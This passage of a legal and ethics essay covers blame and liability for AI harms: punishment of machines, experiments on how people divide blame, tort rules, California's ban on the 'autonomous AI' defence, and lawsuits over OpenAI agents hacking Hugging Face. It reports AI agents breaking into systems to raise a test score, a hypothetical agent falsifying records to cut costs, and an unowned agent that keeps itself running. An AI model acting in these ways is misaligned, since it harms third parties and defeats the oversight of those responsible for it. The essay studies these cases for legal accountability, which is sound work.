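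The deterrence comes from the cost to people, though, and civil damages can impose that cost directly. A criminal court would mainly add condemnation, which has drawbacks. Public demand for revenge would not make punishing a machine just. Punishment might also suggest that the machine is on a par with a human being and has rights of its own. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is not justified. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with broader civil liability, because these would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

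### Punishment or repair

Whether retraining or deleting a system counts as punishment depends on who does it and why. Abbott and Sarch use a definition from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which has five conditions. Punishment must:

- involve pain or something else that people normally consider unpleasant;
- be for breaking a legal rule;
- fall on the actual or supposed offender;
- come from other people, who impose it intentionally;
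- have the authority of the legal system behind it.

A developer that retrains its own model isn't punishing it in Hart's sense, because the developer isn't acting for a court. A court that convicted the booking agent and ordered its deletion would meet Hart's last four conditions. The first, that punishment be unpleasant, is harder to meet, because deletion isn't unpleasant for something that feels nothing.

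Abbott and Sarch offer two ways around this. First, Hart requires only that people normally consider the treatment unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, but sending him there was still punishment. Second, deletion might be bad for a machine the way drought is bad for a tree. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought living things can flourish or fail by the standards of their own kind, whether or not they feel anything. But Joel Feinberg held that a tree has no interests, because interests require desires and something like belief. Abbott and Sarch think AI systems also fail Feinberg's test, but Altehenger and Menges could disagree, since they think many AI systems have states that work like beliefs and desires.

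Even if a machine has interests, setting them back is not always punishment. Repair is meant to prevent further harm, so it should stop once the fault is gone, whereas punishment responds to a past offence and can continue after the danger has passed. The table applies this distinction to the booking agent.

| Measure | When it is only repair | When it would be closer to punishment | Who bears the cost |
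|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Engineers train the model until it stops lying to customers | A court imposes further training as a penalty after the lying has stopped | The developer, and other customers if the model gets worse at their work |
| Suspension | The agent stays offline until engineers fix it | The agent stays offline for a fixed term even if engineers fix it sooner | The venue, which loses its booking service |
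| Deletion | Nobody can make the agent safe | A court destroys the agent although a repaired version would be safe | The owner, who has to replace it |

Retraining is the hardest of the three to see as punishment, because it may leave the model with different goals and nothing to regret. Suspension delays whatever the agent was trying to do, and deletion ends it, so they look more like penalties if an agent's goals count as interests. But deleting one copy may achieve little if the venue can start another from the same model. All three also cost people money, including some who may have done nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch reply that ordinary punishment can also harm innocent people, as when a court imprisons a parent, and that courts should choose narrow remedies over destroying a whole system.

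### Whether blaming machines lets people off

The couple's anger at the agent could distract them from the venue, which told the agent to make as much money as possible and let it cancel bookings. Altehenger and Menges accept that this risk will sometimes outweigh the reasons for blaming the machine, but they answer that in other cases there will be no guilty person to overlook. They also think it may be worth blaming the machine on the spot, to show solidarity with a victim, when the real culprit isn't available. That last point is weak, because an employee can tell the couple that they deserved better without saying that the agent is to blame.

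Companies might also encourage people to blame their machines. Danaher cites early studies in which people held a robot more responsible when it looked more human and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer could therefore try to protect itself by making its robots look more human and explain less of what they do.

Blaming a machine protects people only if they then face less blame, or fewer demands, than they otherwise would. A company whose agent had harmed many customers could test this by sending a randomly chosen group an apology from the agent and the rest the same apology from a manager. Researchers would then count how many customers in each group asked for compensation or complained to a regulator. If fewer did so after the agent's apology, having the agent apologize would be protecting the company.

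Researchers could also check whether companies that publicly blame a model are less likely to change its permissions or the instructions their managers give it. They would have to compare similar incidents, because companies may be more likely to blame the model when their staff were less at fault.

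## How people assign blame between humans and machines

Researchers have started to test how people divide blame between humans and machines, usually by describing an invented incident and asking who was at fault. People blame machines more than humans in some experiments and less in others. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the machine did in each story and how participants could answer.

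### Who chose the crime

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five related experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In each story, hundreds of bank accounts get hacked, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants from the United Kingdom and the United States rated how much blame each party deserved on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone heavily or nobody at all.

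In the first experiment, 50 participants read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI considers several options and decides to hack a bank, which Brown never suggested. On average, participants gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45. They also thought that the AI had done more to cause the loss (80 against 42) and was better able to foresee it (68 against 38). Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% breaking a rule.

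The other four experiments had about 160 participants each and varied the story. The table gives the average blame for each party.

| Story | Human user | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 | – |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI decides to get money and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 | – |
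| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | – |
| Human orders the hacking, developer ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Human orders the hacking, AI has two parts | 93 | 48 (language model), 50 (agent component) | – |
| Human asks for money, AI with two parts chooses hacking | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (agent component) | – |

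The first three rows come from the second experiment. Participants blamed Brown far more than the AI when he ordered the crime, and less than the AI when the AI chose it. The wording may have exaggerated this reversal, because the story calls Brown "a malicious user" only in the version where he orders the hacking.

In the third row, Brown only tells the AI that he would like funds for a political campaign. The AI hacks the bank because it concludes that money would increase its own influence. Carro and Lagnado expected the AI's blame to rise again in this version, but it didn't. People seem to have cared about who decided to break the law, not about how independent the AI was in general. They still gave Brown a blame rating of 49, even though he hadn't asked the AI for anything. Perhaps being asked to rate his blame led them to assume he deserved some.

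The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. In every role, a human got at least 20 points more blame than an AI. Brown got 94 for choosing to hack the bank, and the AI got 74. When one party ordered the other to do it, participants blamed the human more, whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human who obeys a criminal order as sharing the intention behind it, because he could have refused, whereas an AI may seem compelled by its instructions. The comparison is a little rough because they recruited the two groups separately and the second group was about seven years older on average.

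### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the developer's tests show that the AI can identify banks' systems and suggest attacks, but the developer releases it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer fails to run tests that could have predicted the problem. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions.

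When Brown, the user, asked only for money, adding the developer to the scenario lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 36. This is surprising because the new version also gave participants an extra reason to blame Brown, who went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame did not change significantly, and participants blamed the developer as well.

Carro and Lagnado think these results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible when an AI plays the leading part. But a responsibility gap arises when everyone involved has taken reasonable care, and the developer in their experiment had skipped its safety tests. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people would blame a careful developer, and whether they would be right to.

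In the fifth experiment, the AI consists of a language model that works out the steps and an agent component that has the tools to carry them out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants blamed the agent component somewhat more than the language model, although the language model had made the plan. Brown's blame fell to 28, from 50 in the second experiment, even though he had done the same thing. A defence lawyer might therefore help a careless user by describing the AI as several components instead of one system.

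### Jurors who cannot blame the AI

A real American jury cannot assign any fault to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to know where the blame goes instead. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as mock jurors, each judging two of four accidents in which the victim loses $100,000:

- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
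- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the author loses his book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

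The jurors first learned a simplified legal test, under which someone is at fault if they failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault in three phases. In the first, they split 100% between the victim, the user, the AI's deployer and the AI. In the second, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault, and the jurors split 100% between the other three. In the third, the jurors learned how the law turns fault into money and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

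In the first phase, 36% of the jurors who passed an attention check blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. Jurors assigned the AI some fault in a quarter of individual judgments, and did so much more often for the leaked novel (40%) and the deleted records (37%) than for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the diet (10%). They had less reason to blame the AI in the last two cases, because nobody could show that the kidnapping scammer had used the AI's recording, and the AI's diet plan was safe.

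Some jurors treated the AI as an independent wrongdoer. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deleted records because it hadn't checked with anyone first. Another gave it 20% for the leaked novel but thought the deployer was responsible for teaching it not to repeat confidential material. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to give the AI a large share of the blame.

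### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user. From the same answers, they found leakage in either 73% or 27% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on what they assumed should happen to the AI's share.

Three jurors first divided the fault for the leaked novel in the same way, assigning 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the AI, and 15% to the AI. In the second phase, they redistributed the AI's 15% differently. One gave all of it to the deployer. Another increased everyone's share roughly in proportion, so the author's rose to 12%. The third raised the author's share to 25% and the editor's to 45%, but lowered the deployer's to 30%.

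If the deployer should take on all of its AI's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee, the second and third jurors both let blame leak, and leakage occurred in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). If the remaining parties should instead keep their relative shares, only the third juror let blame leak, and leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The second count leaves out two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, because the other parties had no shares to scale up. Both counts ignore very small changes.

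The lower figure is better evidence that jurors turned against victims and users, because the higher one includes people who only divided the AI's share of the blame among the remaining parties. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI for everyone, so no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Since most judgments never blamed the AI, the 26 cases of leakage are only about 7% of all judgments.

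For an individual victim, though, the effect can be large. Suppose that the author's compensation falls in proportion to his own fault and each defendant pays only for its own share. With the third juror's figures, he would receive:

$100,000 × (100% − 25%) = $75,000

The table compares this with the other two jurors' decisions. The last column shows what he would get if the editor had no money.

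| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Author's fault | Deployer's fault | Editor's fault | Author receives | Author receives if the editor can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Shared it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved blame to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The third juror's decision costs the author $15,000 compared with the first juror's, or $25,000 if the editor can't pay. Shifting blame to the user can therefore hurt the victim too. Under the strictest American rule, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so assigning 1% of the fault to a blameless victim would cost them the whole $100,000.

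Interviews in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) suggest one reason people blame users. Participants who considered examples of AI systems behaving badly often said the user should have understood the system's limits, given it clearer instructions or switched to a different one. Others blamed the programmer.

In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors would change their findings to get the payout they wanted. Some jurors learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives victims nothing if they bear half the fault or more. Only 10 of 258 judgments under such rules crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't heard of it. Jurors who crossed it tended to give new arguments about the facts, or no explanation, and didn't mention the money. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving essentially the same reasons as before.

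### Why experiments disagree

Most of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors assigned no fault to the AI, while participants in Carro and Lagnado's first experiment gave an AI a blame rating of 78 out of 100. The tasks were very different. The jurors judged accidents, had just learned a legal definition of fault, and had to take a point from somebody else for every point they gave the AI. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged an AI that had chosen to commit a crime, and they could blame it without reducing anyone else's blame.

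Some experiments ask people to divide blame between a human and a machine in one story, whereas others give the same act to a human in one story and a machine in another. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) took the second approach, with 316 participants and a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. People expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it.

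*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a series of three studies by Malle and Scheutz, found that people blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for killing one to save them. For a human, it was the other way round. So people can hold a machine to a different standard, and whether they blame it more than a human may depend on which choice it makes.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot. Participants thought the act was about equally wrong in all three versions, but when it made local residents ill, they blamed the robot less than the employee or the subcontractor. They even tended to blame the robot less when residents fell ill than when heavy rain diluted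 the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once someone gets hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. In this case, participants may have been thinking of the farming company that used the robot, but the questions didn't ask about it.

In studies of automated driving, whether people blame the machine more than the human depends on how the two are compared. *Road rage against the machine* describes a tendency to blame driverless cars and other autonomous machines more than people for the same harm. But Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blamed an automated system less than a human when the two shared the driving and both made mistakes. These judgments can be consistent, since someone could think both that a driverless car should do better than an ordinary driver and that a human at the wheel should have stepped in.

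Just calling a device AI can change whether people hold it responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared an AI-powered warning system in a car with a purely mechanical one. People thought the AI system shared responsibility with the driver but the mechanical one did not, although they regarded both as mere tools.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 participants, using a story about a two-member team that handles bank loans. The team makes a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story leaves out which member caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. In one experiment, they gave a human employee about 65 when the other member was an AI system and 51 when it was another human.

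This fits fairly well with Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, even though the AI got most of the blame there. People blame the AI when a story makes it clear that the AI made the bad decision, but they assume the human was in charge when they have to guess. Nyilasy and colleagues found that this was partly because people saw the human as having more autonomy than the AI. How much of a mind they saw in the AI made no detectable difference. In earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review, however, people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

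### Blaming AI for one's own mistakes

People may be more willing to blame a machine when they would otherwise have to blame themselves. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) tested this in three experiments with 1,259 participants. In the first, participants imagined that either they or someone named Alex had chosen an "Assertive" setting for a self-driving Tesla, which then hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 to 50, with lower numbers meaning harsher judgments, they rated themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also rated the car as more capable of acting and sensing for itself when it was their own (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7).

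Dong and Bocian used this last rating as a stand-in for the car's responsibility. They concluded from their first two experiments that people attribute more responsibility to AI when they themselves have done wrong than when someone else has. But the first experiment had no human partner to compare with the car, so it couldn't show whether people scapegoat AI differently from how they scapegoat other people.

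Nyilasy and colleagues compared how people blame AI and human partners in their fourth experiment. Participants imagined that either they or someone called Jo worked with a partner on a loan team that had discriminated against applicants. They gave an AI partner 44% of the responsibility when they were on the team and 36% when Jo was. They gave a human partner 55% and 45% in the same two cases. So people blamed the AI more for their own wrongs than for somebody else's, but they shifted about as much blame onto a human partner. They also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI than when it was a human.

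### What the experiments can settle

These experiments help predict how the public and juries will react. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rely on common sense, so ordinary people's intuitions can affect verdicts. The mock jurors' task was also fairly realistic, since real American juries divide fault in percentages.

But the predictions are rough. Researchers can tell participants that an AI "decided, autonomously" to hack a bank, but whether it did would be one of the main disputes in court. Jurors also hear from witnesses and lawyers and argue with one another before reaching a verdict, while these participants read a short story and answered alone.

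All of Carro and Lagnado's experiments involve the same crime, and all of Nyilasy and colleagues' involve bank loans. Nearly all the participants came from English-speaking countries, and many take online surveys for money. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only graduates who had already completed at least 100 studies, so their jurors were probably better at following instructions than typical jurors.

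Averages can also hide differences between participants that would matter to a lawyer choosing a jury. When Brown ordered the hacking, the AI's average blame was 47, with a standard deviation of about 33 points, so many participants must have given it much more or much less.

People's statements about blame may not match their actions. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice to act selfishly. They rated human advisers as slightly more responsible than AI advisers, but the punishments they chose did not follow the same pattern.

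None of this shows who deserves blame. Dividing the AI into two parts cut the blame Brown received almost in half, but describing his software in more detail doesn't make him less blameworthy. Stuart and Kneer accept that people could be mistaken to blame machines, but argue that if enough people do it, the practice will gain moral and legal significance. It could influence the law, since legislators and juries respond to public opinion. The moral claim is weaker, because widespread blame can still be mistaken.

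## Laws that keep responsibility with people

Some jurors want to blame the AI, but no court can order it to pay damages. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs such as carelessness, treats AI systems as objects. They can cause harm but cannot be legally responsible for it. A victim therefore has to find a person or company to sue, and her chances of winning depend heavily on which legal rule she can use.

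### One flood under four rules

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to run the heating in a block of flats and tells it to keep the bills down. The agent must keep every occupied flat above 12°C. During a January frost, while one tenant is on holiday, it changes his flat's record from "occupied" to "vacant" and turns off the heating. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins $40,000 worth of furniture belonging to the woman downstairs. The developer had tested the agent for months, the property company checked its work every week, and neither had reason to expect it to falsify a record.

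People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care to prevent a harm they could have foreseen. Both companies took care, so the woman would probably lose. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts can usually allocate responsibility for AI if either the user controls what the system does or the developer can foresee its uses and harms. In this case neither condition holds.

Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to activities that stay dangerous even when everyone takes care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which always carries some risk that debris will land in the wrong place. Heating flats is not such an activity, so the woman would lose again unless legislators extended the rule to AI agents.

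Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. The woman could argue that the developer should have stopped the agent from editing the records that limited what it could do. If a lock on those records would have been cheap and effective, a court might find the design defective. But she would first have to persuade the court that software is a product, and American courts have disagreed about that.

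Finally, employers have to pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. If a human caretaker had falsified the record to save on heating, the woman could sue the property company without showing that it had hired or supervised him badly. An AI agent isn't an employee and has no legal duties to break, so this rule doesn't help her.

| Rule | What she has to show | Likely result | What the rule assumes about the agent |
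|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company was careless and could have foreseen this kind of harm | She loses | Nothing, because only people's conduct matters |
| Strict liability | The harm came from an activity that the law treats as especially dangerous | She loses unless legislators extend the rule | Only that running it is dangerous |
| Product liability | A defect caused the damage | The developer may have to pay | It is a product with a design |
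| Employer's liability | An employee did wrong while doing his job | She loses, though she would win if a caretaker had done it | It can break a legal duty of its own |

Only employer's liability requires the machine to be capable of wrongdoing. The other three rules would work the same way whether or not the agent had goals. For example, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, even though the tiger has goals.

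Plaintiffs can sue under several legal rules at once. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a woman suing OpenAI over its model GPT-4o claims negligence, strict product liability and negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment applies to people who give something dangerous to someone they should know is unfit to have it.

### California's ban on one defence

Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that another "person or entity" shares the fault.

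The banned defence had rarely been tried. *AB 316* (2025), the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' analysis of the bill that became the section, reports no known case of anyone using it successfully. Its one example is Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

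The section removes one defense without making anyone liable. If the flood happened in California, the property company could not argue that the agent had acted on its own. But it could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to falsify a record, and the woman would probably still lose her negligence claim. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, had feared that the bill would exclude this kind of evidence too. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that it does not.

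People who disagree about machine agency can both support the section. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* traces it to a 1979 remark at IBM that computers cannot be accountable. If they cannot, blaming the agent for the flood is like blaming the boiler. But someone who thinks the agent knowingly did wrong can also accept the section, because an employer can't escape liability by proving that the caretaker acted of his own free will. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further, proposing that courts ask whether the AI intended the harm and, if it did, treat its deployer as having intended it. The machine's state of mind would then matter a great deal, though a company would still pay.

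So the section is not evidence either way about whether machines are agents. But if legislators ever made AI systems legal entities, a defendant might use the section's wording to argue that its own AI system was the other "entity" at fault.

### Denying personhood and dividing fault

Idaho has barred AI from legal personhood since 2022, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and much else. These lists suggest that legislators were worried at least as much about campaigns to give rights to lakes and rivers as about AI. Legislators in Oklahoma and Kentucky have proposed similar bans.

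A bill that Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from personhood, marriage and owning property. Claggett said he wanted a human to remain liable for any misconduct. The bill also declares AI systems to be nonsentient, but whether they are sentient is a factual question that a law can't settle, and the rest of the bill would work without that declaration.

A ban on personhood can stop the property company from making its agent a separate legal person with a few hundred dollars in assets and telling the woman with the ruined furniture to sue the agent. The ban doesn't establish who should pay her or whether the agent did anything morally wrong.

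Colorado divides fault between the developer and the deployer. Its 2024 AI law imposed general duties of care on both, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated systems that make consequential decisions, the National Law Review reports. Suppose a lender's software unfairly turns down applicants because its developer trained it on biased records, and the lender ignores the applicants' complaints. A rule that divides fault can hold each company responsible for its part. It assigns no fault to the software, so all of it stays with organisations that can pay.

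### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it is defective. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. In Europe, then, the woman downstairs would have a much better chance against the developer than under ordinary negligence rules.

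The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only human beings can claim under it and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. A form of foreseeability also still matters, because a manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

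### If an employee had hacked Hugging Face

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, law professor Gabriel Weil applies the rule about employees to the July attack. If an OpenAI employee had carried out the attack to get a better test score, the company would have had to pay for the damage. Because OpenAI's AI agents did it, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent.

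Employers aren't liable for everything their employees do. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score on a test OpenAI had set them, so they were more like the rough bouncer. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable if the law gave AI systems duties they could break.

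By the same reasoning, a company would probably not be liable if its model did harm while pursuing a goal that it had picked up in training and that nobody intended. A rule based on employment would therefore fail to cover models with goals of their own, which could be the most dangerous kind.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is more hopeful about applying the existing rule. It says the test for employer's liability is control over how the work gets done, and that a deployer who can configure, constrain and shut down an agent probably has enough control. But the rule also requires the worker to have committed a legal wrong, which an AI system currently can't do.

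### Hacking without a hacker

The main American law against breaking into computers, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only to people who access a computer intentionally. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026), the software developer Laurie Voss explains why this makes it hard to prosecute anyone for the attack on Hugging Face. Even the offences that cover careless damage require intentional access. OpenAI's staff didn't intend the attack, and although the company's AI agents may have, a prosecutor can't charge them because they are not people.

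No court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without human direction, according to The Indian Express. In the nearest case, AI agents from Perplexity entered private Amazon accounts, but they were working for human users. An appeals court found in August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim under the Act. Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case against the maker of a rogue model would succeed either. He told The Straits Times that the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it went ahead despite being substantially certain that a crime would follow.

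### Negligence and what OpenAI knew

A negligence claim needs no intent, but the plaintiff has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm and didn't take reasonable care. Voss points to a paper on the test, ExploitGym, which OpenAI staff co-wrote and which came out two months before the attack. One of OpenAI's models had captured 210 of the test's targets, but 90 didn't count because the model used a different weakness from the one assigned. The paper also reported that OpenAI's normal safety filters blocked every attempted exploit. OpenAI ran the July test with its safeguards reduced.

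That is good evidence of foreseeability, but OpenAI can reasonably argue that it wasn't careless. Testing what a model can do may require turning its filters off, much as engineers may remove a car's brakes for a crash test. Weil wrote in July that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, since it had trained its models against this behaviour and restricted their network access. OpenAI has since disclosed that its staff had warnings in May and June, which makes its decision to carry on much harder to defend than it looked when Weil was writing.

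Weil would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, as keepers of wild animals are, to avoid arguments about whether they took enough care. He describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that rest on a similar principle. Under these bills, the developer pays if an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or was negligent. The developer of the heating agent would then owe the woman her $40,000, since a human caretaker who falsified the record would have wronged her.

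A developer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of liability no longer deters when the potential harm is greatest. Weil proposes compulsory insurance that starts before a model's release, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face decided not to sue for now, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed a case against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its complaint relies on a state law against knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from doing this through its agents. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

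LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But LASST will still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because barring a defence doesn't prove knowledge. It also has to show that the attack injured LASST itself. It argues that it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public when they could have been working on other projects.

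California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that don't require him to show that anyone at the company meant to hack anything. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

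Neither case appears to have produced a ruling yet. In the state's suit, a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and the exchange of evidence before trial could reveal more about what happened, according to the law professor Daniel Ho (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The public would learn less if OpenAI settled first.

### When a public office uses AI

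Unlike the property company's tenants, who can move out if it blames its agent for the flood, people can't switch to another tax office or benefits agency when theirs makes a mistake. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that treating AI as a moral agent would be especially damaging in such agencies.

In a democracy, officials get their authority from elected representatives, and responsibility has to run back up the same chain. A clerk who refuses someone a pension answers to a manager, who answers to a minister, who answers to voters. Schmitz and Bryson call a gap in this chain of responsibility an "ethics sink" when people fail to notice it because they have wrongly treated something as a moral agent. If the pension office says that its AI made the decision, the applicant may think she has found the responsible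 party when there isn't one.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that digital systems can never rationally count as moral agents, because penalties don't work on them as they do on people. Officials generally follow the rules partly because they care about their jobs, freedom and standing, and nobody can simply switch these concerns off. Engineers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but they can just as easily make it stop responding or delete its memory of the penalties.

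That conclusion is too strong. They have shown that penalties don't work reliably on current machines, but Semler's imagined robot does the right thing because it understands why it is right, without needing to fear punishment. Their practical advice holds even if such a robot is possible. Voters could not remove it from office, so a minister would still have to answer for its decisions.

Schmitz and Bryson think ethics sinks come from choices about design and organisation, so governments can avoid them. They recommend clear lines of human accountability and staff who can check that a system is working correctly. They also recommend against using AI where it would weaken an office's legitimacy or its long-term care for public institutions. An official doesn't need to understand a model's inner workings to check its output. If the model highlights the disputed points in two documents, she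 can read the documents herself. They claim that such checks are always possible in a bureaucracy, which seems doubtful, because an official can't check a prediction that a child will be at risk next year by reading the file.

They also warn against replacing many officials with one system. Public servants have different consciences, so one may question an instruction or report it to the press when another would carry it out. A thousand copies of a model are less likely to disagree with one another, and an office staffed by them might put up little resistance to an extreme policy.

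### People who had no control

The best argument for keeping responsibility with people is that they can act to prevent harm. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to test their systems, and victims know whom to sue. A fine can lead a company to lock the occupancy records, but it has little effect on a machine that owns nothing.

This argument works only if the person who pays could have prevented the harm. California's section covers anyone who "used" an AI system, so it applies to a shopkeeper with one subscription as well as to OpenAI. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that users can't always foresee them. The section lets the shopkeeper argue that she couldn't foresee what the agent did, but she may have to pay a lawyer to make that case. A strict rule for users would be much harsher, which is one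 reason to aim strict rules at developers.

Whether a user had any control can depend on how the developer built the system. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers tools that respond to one instruction by starting a team of sub-agents. It argues that if the design keeps users from seeing what the sub-agents do, the users' failure to step in should not excuse the developer. But *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that a user may bear more of the fault if she had a good way to review an agent's actions and knowingly switched it to run without review. Courts would need reliable records to tell these cases apart, so *Acting with AI* would require whoever controls the logs to preserve them.

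Keeping blame with humans can also mean blaming whoever was nearest. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Voss notes that prosecutors did not charge Uber, although investigators had found that the company disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Similarly, when the mock jurors could no longer blame the AI, some of them shifted its share of the blame to the victim or the user.

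All these rules also need a person or company to apply to. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (2026), P.A. Lopez of the AI Rights Institute argues that corporate liability doesn't cover agents with no owner. Courts could hold whoever started such an agent liable, if they could find that person. But an agent that paid for its own servers might keep running long after its maker had died or gone bankrupt.

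## Legal duties, companies and personhood for machines

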